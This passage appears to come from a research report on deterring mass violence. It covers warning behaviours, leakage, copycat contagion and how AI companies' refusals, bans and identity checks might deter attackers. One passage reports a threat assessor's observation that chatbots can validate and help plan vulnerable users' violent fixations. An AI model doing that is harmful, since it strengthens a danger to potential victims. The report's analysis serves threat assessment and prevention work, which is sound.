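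This finding doesn't establish that guards triple the number of deaths, because schools don't get guards at random. Those that hire them may be larger or may have had more reason to expect violence, and the researchers had no data on the surrounding communities. With 29 cases, a few very deadly attacks could also strongly affect the result.

Even if schools did hire guards at random, the study would have another problem, because it includes only schools where someone attacked or arrived ready to attack. Suppose ten people are thinking of attacking schools with guards. Five would kill nobody and five would kill two people each, an average of one death per attack. If the guards deter the five who would kill nobody and one of the others, four attacks remain, with eight deaths. The average has doubled to two, although the guards have saved two lives. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that they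 could not measure shootings that guards had deterred, so it is hard to accept their statement that the data suggest no association between armed officers and deterrence.

The study also did not test its suggestion that a guard may be an incentive to a suicidal attacker, which would have required comparing suicidal attackers with others. The suggestion is plausible for a few people. About 70% of the attackers were current students and another 15% were former students, so many would have known about the guard and come anyway. But the study does not include students who might have attacked but stayed home because they knew about the guard.

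A better design would include schools that had no shooting. *Protocol for a nationwide case-control study of firearm violence prevention tactics* sets out such a study, and describes the ability of school security measures to deter shootings as "largely untested". Even without that evidence, the share of schools with security cameras has risen from less than 20% in 1999 to more than 80% now.

### Choice, delay and access to means

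An attacker who is ready to die may still be deterred, because he may care whom he attacks, when and how. About 70% of the attackers in the Violence Project's database knew at least some of their victims. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues found a high degree of planning, such as collecting weapons or visiting possible locations, in 46 of the 170 attackers they studied. People who choose and prepare in this way can find that a plan has become too difficult.

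An obstacle may send an attacker to another target instead of stopping him. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Patrick Swan's review of a book on deterrence, compares denial to securing a car, which makes thieves more likely to look for an easier target. But Nagin reports no evidence that concentrating police on high-crime places pushed much crime into the surrounding area, and in some studies crime in that area fell too. An attacker with a grievance may be even less likely to switch targets. A man who wants revenge on his former colleagues gains little by attacking strangers in another town, whereas someone who wants to kill as many people as possible can choose any crowd.

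Attackers can also postpone or abandon an attack, but there is much less evidence about those who do, because the databases start from attacks that happened. For *A Multi-Level, Multi-Method Investigation* (Peterson, 2021), the full report behind the Violence Project's figures, the researchers interviewed five people with personal knowledge of averted mass shootings, but the report includes only their interviews with five imprisoned attackers. It says that more than 80% of the attackers in the database were in a crisis beforehand, unable to cope with their situation. Some crises pass, so delaying an attack may sometimes be enough to prevent it.

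Suicide prevention gives the best reason to think so. When Britain replaced poisonous coal gas with natural gas in homes during the 1960s and 1970s, suicides by gas almost disappeared, and total suicides fell too. Many people who lost access to one method evidently didn't turn to another. The method matters because some leave little chance of survival. Czeisler and Czeisler note that more than 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal.

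The comparison with mass violence has limits. A suicidal crisis can be brief, while the boy in Pirkkala prepared for six months, which gave him plenty of time to find another way if one plan failed. Still, some attackers get their means from places that other people control. More than 80% of those who carried out mass shootings at schools had stolen guns from relatives. Peterson estimates that background checks on every gun sale or transfer might have prevented at least 16 mass shootings, about a tenth of those in the database, and saved more than 100 lives. That assumes the attackers would not have found guns elsewhere, but some probably would have.

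Without a gun, the attacker has a lower chance of success, and looking for one takes effort. The search also takes time, during which V may fall. If his crisis passes and V + N drops from 10 to 1, he no longer attacks, even with the original 0.8 chance of success, because the expected benefit is now 0.8 and the expected cost is still 1.5.

### How AI safeguards deter

The same distinctions apply to AI companies' safeguards. The table shows the model's predictions for each safeguard, not test results.

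| Safeguard | Punishment or denial | Main effect in the formula | When it could stop someone who expects to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of prosecution | Punishment | Raises p or S | Rarely |
| Account ban | Both | Lowers q, raises C; costs him the account | If he still needs the chatbot |
| Identity check | Both | Raises p and C | If he can't or won't pass it |
| Refusal | Denial | Lowers q | If he can't get the help elsewhere |
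| Friction, such as a delay or an extra step | Denial | Raises C and takes time | If his intention weakens while he waits |

A chatbot's refusal can take away only the uplift, meaning the chance of success its help would have added. Suppose an attacker values success at 10 and attacks only if his expected benefit exceeds 1.5. If the chatbot would raise his chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8, he attacks even when it refuses, because his expected benefit is still 7. Now suppose he wants a weapon he has no idea how to make, and the chatbot would raise his chance from 0.02 to 0.2. With its help his expected benefit is 2 and he attacks, but without it his expected benefit is only 0.2 and he gives up. His motive is the same in both cases, so whether a refusal stops him depends on how much he needs the help. This supports the companies' emphasis on weapons that take expertise to make.

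An identity check deters through the threat of punishment when it lets the police trace an account to a person. This could worry a scammer, but an attacker who expects to die and wants the world to know his name has no reason to hide it. The check deters by denial when it keeps someone out, such as a person who is too young or can't produce a document. He may then use a friend's account or another company's model, so the effect depends on how easily he can get either one.

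A ban punishes someone who values the account and denies the tool to someone who still needs it. It could also make things worse if an attacker takes it as one more humiliation. Peterson warns that criminally charging people for making threats may increase the risk of violence by deepening their grievance and crisis. That would raise V in the formula. Peterson's report doesn't test the idea, and losing a chatbot account is far milder than facing a criminal charge, so the risk from bans may be small. Still, it gives companies a reason to consider what they say when they close an account and whether they offer the person any help.

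According to the formula, friction does little to deter an attacker. If an extra step doubles the effort from 1 to 2, the expected cost rises from 1.5 to 2.5, still far below the benefit of 8. Friction helps mainly by causing delay, which matters only if the person's intention weakens or someone intervenes in the meantime. A five-minute wait may interrupt an impulse, but it is unlikely to stop someone who has been planning for months.

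Threats of prosecution are probably least effective against a person who expects to die, although legal liability may change the behaviour of AI companies, which have a future to protect. An attacker who doesn't care about a trial still has good reason to fear a police visit before the attack, because the police could stop him. Reporting him in time would therefore work by denial rather than by the threat of punishment.

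A user who knows that a company reports threats to the police may still plan an attack but stop mentioning it to the chatbot. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues similarly argue that when people reveal their plans to friends, teachers or coworkers, each disclosure is a chance to prevent an attack, and a bad response discourages others from speaking.

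## How a grievance becomes an attack and what attackers disclose first

Most attackers take time to decide on violence and prepare for it, which gives other people a chance to notice. The researchers Frederick Calhoun and Steve Weston divided this process into steps, now known as the pathway to violence. It starts with a grievance. At the next step, ideation, the person decides that violence is justified and necessary. He then researches and plans the attack, prepares by getting a weapon and anything else he needs, gets past any security around the target, and attacks.

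Suppose a man blames his manager for his dismissal. For weeks he only complains about her. Then he decides that she deserves to die and starts finding out when she leaves the office. If he already has a gun, he can skip most of the preparation. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI study of 63 American shooters, found that 35% already had a gun that they did not seem to have acquired for the attack, while another 40% bought one legally for the purpose.

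### Where people leave the pathway

People drop out at every step. Many people with grievances never think of violence, and many who fantasise about it never plan any. Some who begin planning never attack because someone intervenes or they change their minds, according to *Where the Attack Cycle Intersects the Pathway to Violence*, an article by the security consultancy TorchStone Global. The article gives no figures for each step, and they would be hard to collect because someone who gives up after ideation has little reason to tell anyone how far they got.

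ASIS International's *Fast Facts*, a note for security managers, points out that the steps don't always come in order and that people can move through them quickly. Four of the 63 shooters the FBI studied took less than a day to plan and prepare. But all four had already behaved in ways that worried someone, and three had an identifiable grievance.

An obstacle late in an attacker's preparations may not prevent the attack. In September 2016, a U.S. gun-shop owner refused to sell to a 20-year-old because something about him seemed "off". Hours later, the young man killed five people in a department store with a relative's gun. The case comes from the U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), a study of 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020.

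A grievance can also last for decades before a new event makes it urgent. In 2017, a 64-year-old man drove into mourners at a funeral, injuring twelve. He had long blamed a state mental health department for its treatment of his daughter, who had died the year before. Two days before the attack, he read the obituary of a former employee of the department. Neither that employee nor the people he hit had anything to do with his daughter's case. Silver and colleagues consider it a sign of growing danger when a grievance spreads like this from particular people to a whole institution or community.

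Such a man is hard to classify as a terrorist, a stalker or a mass murderer, and researchers have traditionally studied these groups separately. *Grievance-fuelled violence* (2023), a report from the Australian Institute of Criminology, argues for treating them together because political, criminal and personal motives overlap. The pathway makes this easier because it describes how far someone has moved towards an attack, whatever his grievance.

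A chatbot's refusal to give technical help applies at the research and preparation steps. It doesn't address the two earlier steps, grievance and ideation, and Varga is concerned that a chatbot may help someone move from grievance to ideation.

### The eight warning behaviours

Only the attacker knows exactly where he is on the pathway, so threat assessors, who are trained to judge and manage the danger a person poses, have to work from what other people can see. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and three colleagues therefore listed eight types of warning behaviour, which are changes in conduct that precede a planned attack and are related to it. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) sets out all eight.

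| Warning behaviour | What an assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack, or the start of one |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause |
| Identification | A wish to be a warrior, to resemble earlier attackers or to act for a cause |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the plan, that tests whether he is capable of it |
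| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm a target |
| Last resort | Growing desperation or distress, in words or actions |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat made to the target or the police |

Many people have intense interests, so an assessor who suspects fixation also looks for damage to the person's work or relationships. Identification goes beyond fixation because the person has begun to see himself as a soldier or as the successor to an earlier killer.

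An energy burst usually comes in the last weeks, days or hours before an attack, when the person may be too busy preparing to post much online. Anyone who watches only what he writes, such as a company monitoring his messages, might wrongly conclude that he has lost interest.

Meloy built the eight behaviours into the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, which assessors use for people who might commit terrorism alone. Acklin, Topping and colleagues, in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (2025), describe how it works. Besides the warning behaviours, it has ten "distal characteristics", which are less closely connected in time to an attack:

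- a personal grievance joined to moral outrage about the suffering of a group
- an ideology that justifies violence
- failure to join an extremist or other group
- dependence on an online community
- thwarted career or academic goals
- more rigid thinking, with anger turning to contempt and disgust
- failure to form lasting sexual relationships
- mental disorder
- creativity and innovation
- a history of criminal violence

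Ideally, the assessor interviews the person, talks to people who know him and reads any official records. The assessor marks each item as present or absent, starting with the warning behaviours. A single warning behaviour means the case needs active management, while distal characteristics alone call only for monitoring. The instrument helps assessors decide who needs attention first, and its manual doesn't claim it can predict who will attack.

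The items leave room for judgement. Acklin and colleagues had two trained people score the same case, mainly to compare their scores with ChatGPT's. The two agreed on all eight warning behaviours but on only eight of the ten distal characteristics. One scorer took the man's four marriages as a failure to form lasting relationships, and the other did not.

Larger tests have given mixed results. In a 2015 study of terrorists in Europe, scorers' agreement averaged 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A 2023 study that used a different statistic found values from 0.20 to 0.63. Meloy, who co-wrote both the 2015 study and the paper with Acklin, owns the instrument and earns money from it. Even when assessors agree on which signs a case shows, they could all be wrong about what the signs mean.

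### What two American studies found

The FBI and Secret Service studies are among the most detailed accounts of what attackers did before their attacks. They differ in the attacks they cover and in their sources.

| | Silver and colleagues (FBI) | U.S. Secret Service |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 63 shooters, 2000–2013 | 180 attackers in 173 attacks, 2016–2020 |
| Attacks included | Shootings in public places | Attacks with any weapon that injured or killed at least three people |
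| Main source | Police files | Public information |
| Grievance | 79% of shooters | 51% of attacks |
| Planning | At least a week in 77% of the 34 cases where the time was known | Specific steps known in 31% of attacks |
| Concerning conduct or communications | 100% of shooters | 76% of attackers |

In both studies the grievances were mostly personal. A third of the shooters in the FBI study were reacting mainly to something a person had done to them, and another 16% to something an employer had done. Ideology or hatred of a group was the main grievance for fewer than 7%. The Secret Service study found ideological, political or bias-related motives in a larger share of attacks, 18%, but it allowed an attack to have several motives. It found a desire for fame in only 6%.

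The FBI's figures are probably higher partly because it used police files, which contain interviews with relatives and the attacker's own writings that news reports often lack. The Secret Service could not determine a motive for 18% of the attacks it studied, and the 31% figure for planning is a minimum because it includes only preparations that became public.

The FBI's sample has its own bias. Silver and colleagues started with 160 shootings and kept those with detailed files. The shootings they kept had killed more people on average and were more likely to have taken place in a school or a house of worship. They also left out shootings that seemed spontaneous, such as fights that escalated. They found some evidence of planning in every remaining case, but that exclusion made this result almost certain.

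Attackers were also under strain. The shooters the FBI studied had an average of 3.6 serious sources of stress in the year before the attack, such as debt, trouble at work or a failing marriage. About a third of the attackers the Secret Service studied seem to have acted after a specific triggering event, such as an eviction notice or a spouse's decision to file for divorce. Silver and colleagues found similar events and concluded that these events affected the timing of an attack more than the decision to commit one.

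### What other people noticed and did

Most of these attackers had people around them who could notice warning signs. All 63 shooters in the FBI's study lived with someone or had significant contact with another person, in person or online. On average, each showed between four and five kinds of concerning behaviour. Fellow students noticed such behaviour in 11 of the 12 shooters who were students, and partners noticed it in 13 of the 15 who were in a relationship.

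People often shared their worries with nobody but the shooter. In 83% of the FBI's cases, someone raised concerns with the shooter directly. In 54%, at least one person who had noticed something did nothing, and in 41%, someone told the police about concerning behaviour. The Secret Service judged that 116 of the 180 attackers it studied had done or said something alarming enough to need an immediate response. For 39 of those 116, nobody told anyone who was in a position to act.

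A report to the police doesn't always help, either. Before a 19-year-old killed 17 people at his former high school in 2018, his guardians had called the police twice about his guns, and a friend of his late mother had told the authorities she feared he was "a Columbine in the making". According to the family's lawyers, the mother of a man who killed 23 people at a superstore in 2019 had called the police weeks earlier because he had bought a rifle. The officer asked whether he was suicidal or had made threats. When she said no, the officer told her he could legally own the gun, and the police took no further action.

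The U.S. Secret Service concludes that communities shouldn't wait for a threat that names the target, place and time. Few of the attackers it studied made one. Thirteen indicated that an attack was imminent, but some did so only vaguely or only minutes before it began.

### Leakage and direct threats

O'Toole introduced the idea of leakage in a 2000 study of school violence for the FBI. She defined it as any clue to a student's feelings, fantasies or intentions that might signal violence, even a drawing or a tattoo. Meloy and O'Toole later narrowed the definition to someone letting a third party know that he means to harm a target. He may do this deliberately or by accident, and he may give a date and place or only hint.

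A direct threat is one made to the target or the police. Meloy and O'Toole quote an adolescent killer who told his victims, "Tomorrow you find out if you live or die." Another asked, "Wouldn't it be fun to kill all those jocks?", which is leakage if he said it to a friend.

Attackers more often leak their intent to third parties than threaten their targets directly, although the difference varies by group. Meloy and O'Toole cite a study in which 67% of 30 adult mass murderers leaked. Only 20% of the nonpsychotic murderers directly threatened their targets, and none of the psychotic ones did. None of the 58 attackers in two studies of attacks on public figures had directly threatened the target or the police. Adolescents seem less careful. In a sample of 34 adolescent mass murderers, 58% made threatening statements beforehand, usually to third parties, and most also threatened their victims.

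Silver and colleagues found leakage by 35 of the 63 shooters in the FBI's study (56%), including seven of the eight who were under 18 and about half of the adults. Of the 40 shooters who had a particular target, 22 had threatened or confronted that target, nearly always in person. The Secret Service used a broader category and found that two-thirds of the 180 attackers it studied had said, written or recorded something threatening or otherwise concerning. Seventy-six of the 180 had threatened to harm others, directly or indirectly.

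An attacker has good reason not to warn his target. A school that receives a threat may call the police or lock its doors, which lowers his chance of success. A remark to a friend is less risky, because the friend may not believe it or may not want to betray him. Still, a direct threat can be serious. Meloy and O'Toole note that the closer the relationship between the two people, the more predictive a threat is of violence.

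### To whom attackers disclose, and why

Friends and relatives hear much of what attackers disclose. In an early Secret Service study of 37 school attacks, at least one person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack in 81% of cases, and more than one knew in 59%. Attackers have also told people they barely knew. One of the shooters the FBI studied talked to a petrol station clerk about killing "a family", and Robert Kennedy's assassin told a rubbish collector of his intention weeks before the shooting in 1968.

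Some attackers told professionals about their violent thoughts beforehand. Five months before a student shot dozens of people from a university tower in Austin in 1966, he told a campus psychiatrist that he had fantasised about going up the tower with a rifle and shooting people. The psychiatrist took no action and said afterwards that he had heard similar talk from other students.

Anyone who hears a leak faces the same difficulty. After a school shooting in Finland in 2007, a young man told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his own school and start shooting. She thought he was joking. He killed ten people there the next year. In the FBI's sample, nobody who heard leakage reported it to the police, though people did report other behaviour. Silver and colleagues suggest that listeners feared overreacting or didn't know what the police would do. *Foreshadowing targeted violence* (Silver,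 Horgan and Gill, 2017) examined leakage more closely in 115 public mass murderers, because earlier research had mostly just counted how often it happened.

Attackers seem to have several reasons for disclosing their plans. Some need help and try to persuade a friend or relative to take part in the preparations, while others want credit. In 30% of the FBI's cases, the shooter prepared a manifesto, video or similar message claiming and explaining the attack, usually close to the time of the shooting.

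Attackers may also disclose a plan because they want company. A 14-year-old who attacked an elementary school in 2016 had told an online group what he was going to do. Its members shared his interest in school attacks, and he later said they were the first people who had ever wanted to talk to him. Discussing the plan was a way for him to belong, and the group was unlikely to report him.

Others may want someone to stop them. Two of the attackers the Secret Service studied had asked people for help because they were afraid of what they might do. An unstated wish to be stopped could explain other disclosures, since many attackers are suicidal and suicidal people often give some sign of their intentions. But an attacker's motive for talking is hard to establish after his death, and the same remark can be both a boast and a plea for help.

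An expressive attacker may be more likely than a strategic one to leak his plans. If he wants attention, he can start to enjoy it before the attack, while a group that hopes to extort money gains nothing by telling acquaintances. None of these studies compared the two, so this is a guess. If it is right, the attackers least deterred by the threat of punishment may also give the most warning.

### What a sample of attackers cannot show

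All these percentages measure how many attackers leaked, but a teacher or an AI company needs to know how many people who say such things go on to attack. A sign can be very common among attackers and still be nearly useless for finding them. For example, 93% of the attackers the Secret Service studied had experienced at least one serious source of stress within five years of the attack, but so have most people who never hurt anyone.

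Silver and colleagues call their study purely descriptive and warn readers not to use it as a checklist. They had no comparison with the general population for most behaviours, but suicidal thoughts are an exception. At least 21 of the 63 shooters had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within a year of the attack, while 4% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015. Such thoughts were therefore perhaps eight times as common among the shooters, but attackers are so rare that almost nobody with suicidal thoughts will attack anyone.

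Hindsight adds to the problem. After a shooting, investigators search the attacker's devices and interview everyone who knew him, and an odd remark from two years earlier now looks like a warning. Nobody investigates angry men who never attack anyone this way. If researchers did, they might find many of the same remarks.

A better study would compare attackers with people who made similar statements but did not intend to act on them, and with people who planned attacks that others prevented. The Secret Service published a study of averted school plots in 2021. Studying averted plots can show how people reacted in time, but it overstates how often plotters talk, because a plot that nobody hears about is much less likely to be averted. Some of these plots might also not have led to an attack even if nobody had intervened.

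The research gives good reason to take leakage seriously when it occurs. The absence of known leakage proves little, since 44% of the shooters the FBI studied had none. The research is much less useful for deciding how worried to be about a particular remark.

### Whether telling a chatbot counts

Typing a plan into a chatbot may not count as telling a third party. Meloy and O'Toole wrote that third parties are "typically other people", which seems to exclude a chatbot, but they also allowed for means of communication that nobody had invented yet. Under TRAP-18, an internet audience can count as the third party, but a private chat has no obvious audience.

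Meloy and O'Toole's examples of leakage are broader than their definition. They count the diary in which Robert Kennedy's assassin wrote for months that Kennedy must die, although he was not writing to anyone and believed that the writing itself would make it happen. They require only that threat assessors or mental health professionals could have discovered the leakage before the attack. A diary in a locked drawer barely meets this condition, while a conversation on a company's servers meets it more easily, provided that the company looks and passes on what it finds.

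By this reasoning, telling a chatbot can count as leakage, but it helps prevent an attack only if someone who can act learns of it. In April 2026 the magazine Mother Jones reported on interviews with five leaders in threat assessment, some of whom had seen a rise in dangerous cases involving chatbots. The article notes that members of the public can see a disturbing social media post and report it, while usually only the AI company can see a chat. On many business accounts, even the company seldom looks at the chats. Staff do sometimes learn of a conversation. OpenAI's staff learned of one eight months before the user committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

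The published rates of leakage may not apply to what attackers tell chatbots, because the Secret Service's sample ends in 2020 and the FBI's in 2013, both before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly all of the 63 shooters in the FBI's sample had worried people through what they said aloud, and only ten through what they did online. Someone might tell a chatbot things that he would never tell a friend, because it won't respond with shock and he assumes that nobody will call the police. That would create warnings where there were none before. But if he talks to the chatbot instead of his friend, a person who could have helped him hears nothing, so the net effect could be helpful or harmful.

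Unlike a diary, a chatbot also answers. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that she was seeing "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people look to a chatbot for validation and can also use it to plan. If she is right, the conversation that reveals a fixation may also strengthen it. Her evidence comes from cases serious enough to reach a threat assessor, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens among ordinary users.

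### AI as a source of grievance

The attacker's grievance can also be AI itself. On 10 April 2026, according to a federal complaint, a 20-year-old from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He then allegedly walked to the company's headquarters and told security staff he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators said he had a list of the home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors, and had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers".

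Grievances about technology have led to violence before. In England in 1811, textile workers began to destroy the knitting frames that threatened their livelihoods. An American opponent of industrial society later sent bombs to scientists and executives for 17 years, killing three people. A grievance can also come from a false belief. In 2020, after rumours that 5G phone networks spread the coronavirus, people in Britain destroyed about 90 phone masts.

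AI could cause many kinds of grievance. People may lose their jobs to it, pay more for electricity because of a data centre, or blame a chatbot for a relative's suicide. When an automated system refuses someone's claim for benefits, he may never find out who was responsible. He might then target someone he can identify, such as a chief executive or a councillor, even if that person had no part in the decision.

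This explains how such a person might choose a target better than why he would attack. Hundreds of millions of people are uneasy about AI, but only a handful have allegedly turned to violence. Most people who are uneasy about AI have stayed at the first step of the pathway or never had a grievance strong enough to reach it.

Someone who attacks because he fears extinction also doesn't fit the usual description of an expressive attacker. If he believes that killing executives would slow AI down, he is strategic, because he is using violence as a means to an end. But the threat of prison may do little to deter him, because he thinks everyone's life is at stake. In the deterrence formula, the value he puts on the act outweighs almost any punishment.

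The warning behaviours help separate a potential attacker from the many people who share his opinions. An essay arguing that AI may destroy humanity is not leakage, because it reveals no intent to harm anyone, and some people who build AI have said the same. A list of executives' home addresses is much closer to planning. An AI company that treated its critics as dangerous would accuse many innocent people and might convince a few of them that peaceful protest is useless. It could still miss the attacker, who may hate AI too much to confide in a chatbot.

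## How earlier attacks shape later ones

On 21 January 2023, a man killed 11 people at a dance hall in Monterey Park, California. Two days later, another man killed seven people at two farms in Half Moon Bay, a few hundred miles away. Both attackers were Asian men in their late sixties or early seventies, so people wondered whether the second had copied the first. The Trace (2023), a newsroom that covers gun violence, found no clear evidence that he had.

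When people call mass violence contagious, they may mean that attacks cluster in time, that attackers imitate particular predecessors, or that publicity rewards attackers and so encourages others. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, attacks can cluster by chance, and a teenager can imitate an attack from before he was born.

### Whether attacks cluster in time

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, looked for clusters with a self-exciting model, in which each attack briefly raises the rate of later ones. Seismologists use similar models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The number of attacks to expect on a given day has two parts:

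expected attacks = background rate + n × sum over earlier attacks of (share of each attack's effect that falls on that day)

The background rate covers attacks that would have happened anyway, and n is the average number of further attacks each attack directly triggers. This triggering effect is strongest just after an attack and then fades exponentially.

Towers and colleagues fitted the model to 232 American killings of at least four people between 2006 and 2013. For the 176 that involved guns, n was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56) and the effect lasted 13 days on average. For 188 school shootings, n was 0.22 and the effect again lasted an average of 13 days. They found no significant effect for shootings that killed three people or fewer, perhaps because these are too common to attract much attention.

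The fitted value also gives the size of a whole chain of attacks. One attack triggers 0.30 others on average, those trigger 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 more, and so on. As long as n is below 1, the average total, including the first attack, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

With n = 0.30, this comes to 1/0.70, or about 1.43 attacks in total, so preventing one attack would also prevent 0.43 later ones on average. The ends of the confidence interval give totals of 1.14 and 2.27. The risk on any one day is still low. The 176 gun killings amount to a 6% chance of one somewhere in the country on any given day, and in this model an attack raises that chance by about two percentage points the next day.

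Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, studied the same 232 killings and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the clusters in the data with those in 500 simulations that scattered the killings over random dates, and found no evidence of short-term contagion.

*Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez, 2018) attributes the disagreement over contagion largely to a 14-day cut-off. Lankford and Tomek counted how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one. Mass killings were frequent enough that chance alone would put about 69% of them in that window, while the contagion model predicts 71%. The actual figure was 71%, but 232 killings were too few to distinguish the two predictions. The contagion model predicts extra killings in the first few days and fewer after about a week, and a two-week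 total hides most of that pattern. When Towers and colleagues compared the gaps day by day, the contagion model fitted better, both in the original data and in 102 killings from 2014 to 2017.

This is a good answer to Lankford and Tomek's method, but it doesn't establish contagion. The contagion model was compared with one that assumed a constant rate of attacks, so a model based on any other cause of clustering could also have fit better. Fox, who manages the Northeastern database of mass killings, gave The Trace two examples of such causes, economic conditions and the school calendar. The 2015 analysis accounted for slow trends and the school year, but it could still have missed shorter-lived causes.

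Researchers usually suggest that contagion spreads through the news, but many mass killings happen at home and get little national coverage. Fox and four colleagues therefore looked only at mass public shootings, and measured how much newspapers, television and the Associated Press reported on them. Coverage jumped in the first three days, but they found no sign that it led to more shootings. In *Random Acts of Violence?*, King and Jacobson examined 323 mass killings and found that, within types such as family or public killings, the time since the last one did not help predict the next. Both studies could have missed a small effect, because dividing the attacks by type leaves few of each.

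The definition of a mass shooting matters at least as much as the method used to study it. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) applied one model to four lists of American mass shootings. The model did not fix in advance how quickly one shooting's effect on later ones fades. The last column below applies the chain formula to the paper's estimates.

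| List | What it counts | Attacks | n | Triggered attacks that come within two weeks | Average chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | At least 3 people shot | 477 | 0.90 | 23% | 10.1 |
| Stanford | At least 3 people shot | 262 | 0.72 | 60% | 3.5 |
| Gun Violence Archive | At least 4 people shot | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% | 2.9 |
| Mother Jones | At least 3 people killed, with stricter criteria | 92 | 0.46 | 2% | 1.8 |

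It is hard to believe that each attack on the Brady list led to nine others. Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant background rate, so if shootings became more common for some other reason, such as a change in gun sales, their model would count much of the increase as contagion. They acknowledge that a changing background rate might work better.

Diouane and Silver (2026) studied 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024 in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*. They estimated that each attack whose perpetrator survived triggered an average of 0.34 later attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene, compared with 0.14 for each attack whose perpetrator died. They suggest that the difference arises because investigations and trials keep a surviving attacker in the news for longer. But the interval around the larger estimate runs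 from 0.09 to 0.81, and their method assumes that every effect lies between 0 and 1, so it could not have produced an estimate of exactly zero.

Short-term contagion is therefore possible but unproven. If it exists, an n of around 0.3 is more plausible than the much higher values in the table.

### Imitation of particular attackers

The evidence for imitation is much stronger, because some attackers have said whom they were copying. Langman (2017), in *Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers*, collected 32 cases, mostly school attacks, in which the attackers acknowledged role models or a desire for fame. A young man in South Carolina said of an earlier school shooter, "I think I may have copied her." In 1988 he read a magazine article about her attack every day until he carried out his own, less than four months later.

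Many of the others drew on the 1999 massacre by two students at Columbine High School in Colorado. Later attackers quoted the killers' writings, copied their clothes or chose dates connected with them. One persuaded his mother to drive him from North Carolina to see the school. These imitators were then imitated themselves. Langman traces a line of influence from Columbine through Virginia Tech, Northern Illinois University and Sandy Hook to attacks in Colorado and Oregon, without claiming that each attack caused the next. The young Finn who told his half-sister that he might start shooting at his school was also an imitator. He had visited and photographed the school attacked the previous year and had begun to dress like the attacker.

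Langman found that these people were drawn to earlier killers for personal reasons, such as feeling similar to them or sympathizing with their supposed cause. Most were not looking for methods. Sometimes they were mistaken about the cause. Early news reports portrayed the Columbine killers as victims taking revenge on athletes and other groups, although the pair had attacked the school as a whole. A boy who stabbed fellow students in Pennsylvania in 2014 said he came "from the same crop" because he had been bullied.

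Langman chose these cases for their clear evidence, so they can't show how common imitation is. In a 2024 study described in PsyPost's *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters*, Adam Lankford and Jason Silva compiled 205 cases of attackers influenced by earlier ones. They compared these copycats and their role models with random pairs drawn from a list of 857 attackers. The real pairs were nearly three times as likely as the random ones to have chosen the same kind of location. They were also closer in age, and their attacks were 39% more likely to end the same way, whether by suicide, arrest or death at the hands of police.

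On average, the copycats attacked almost eight years after their role models, and nearly 80% waited more than a year. This delay helps reconcile the research on imitation with the research on clusters, because a model that tests for extra attacks within a few weeks would miss most of these copycats. A finding of no short-term contagion is therefore weak evidence against imitation. Lankford and Tomek acknowledged that longer-term copycat effects may exist.

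Copycats also killed ten fewer people on average than their role models. Lankford and Silva consider several explanations, including the possibility that an act loses force as people copy it. A simpler explanation is that people choose famous killers as role models, and killers often become famous because they killed many people. Most attackers, copycats or not, would have killed fewer people than these role models.

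Some attackers imitate earlier attackers from other countries as well as their own. De Andrade Melo, Silva and Sánchez Gil (2025) found only a small number of copycat mass shootings outside the United States between 1999 and 2022. In the countries with more of these shootings, local attackers had also become role models.

### Communities that celebrate killers

A teenager who admires a past killer can now easily find others who do. The best-known network is the True Crime Community, an online fandom distinct from the harmless interest in true crime stories. According to the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *TikTok Serving as a Refuge for a Fandom* (2026), its members glorify mass killers in memes, edited clips and AI-generated videos. The fandom has spread from older sites such as Tumblr to TikTok, and the organization links it to a growing number of plots and attacks, often by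 teenagers. CBS News' *How an American teen who idolized mass shooters became one himself* reports that the student who attacked Apalachee High School in Georgia had nurtured his obsession with mass shooters in the fandom.

In The Jerusalem Post's *'True Crime Community' encourages teens in copycat killings*, the researcher Katherine Keneally says the True Crime Community "humanizes school shooters" by suggesting that humanity is to blame. This could make violence easier to justify. A lonely teenager also gains friends who understand his references, and he may fear losing them if his interest fades.

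Most fans are probably not going to attack anyone. CREST's *How not to make a violent copycat* describes research on Columbine fans, many of whom sympathised with the bullying they believed the killers had suffered but did not condone the killings. It concludes that these fandoms are "not straightforward incubators of violence". The accounts that link the community to attacks mostly start from attackers and work backwards, so they can't show whether it made those people violent, attracted people who already were, or both.

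### Fame as a reward

Some attackers have said they wanted to be famous. In November 1966, a few months after the university tower shooting in Austin, a young man attacked a beauty college in Arizona and said he had wanted to make a name for himself. Another wrote, before his 2015 attack in Oregon, that an unknown killer had become known to everyone within a day.

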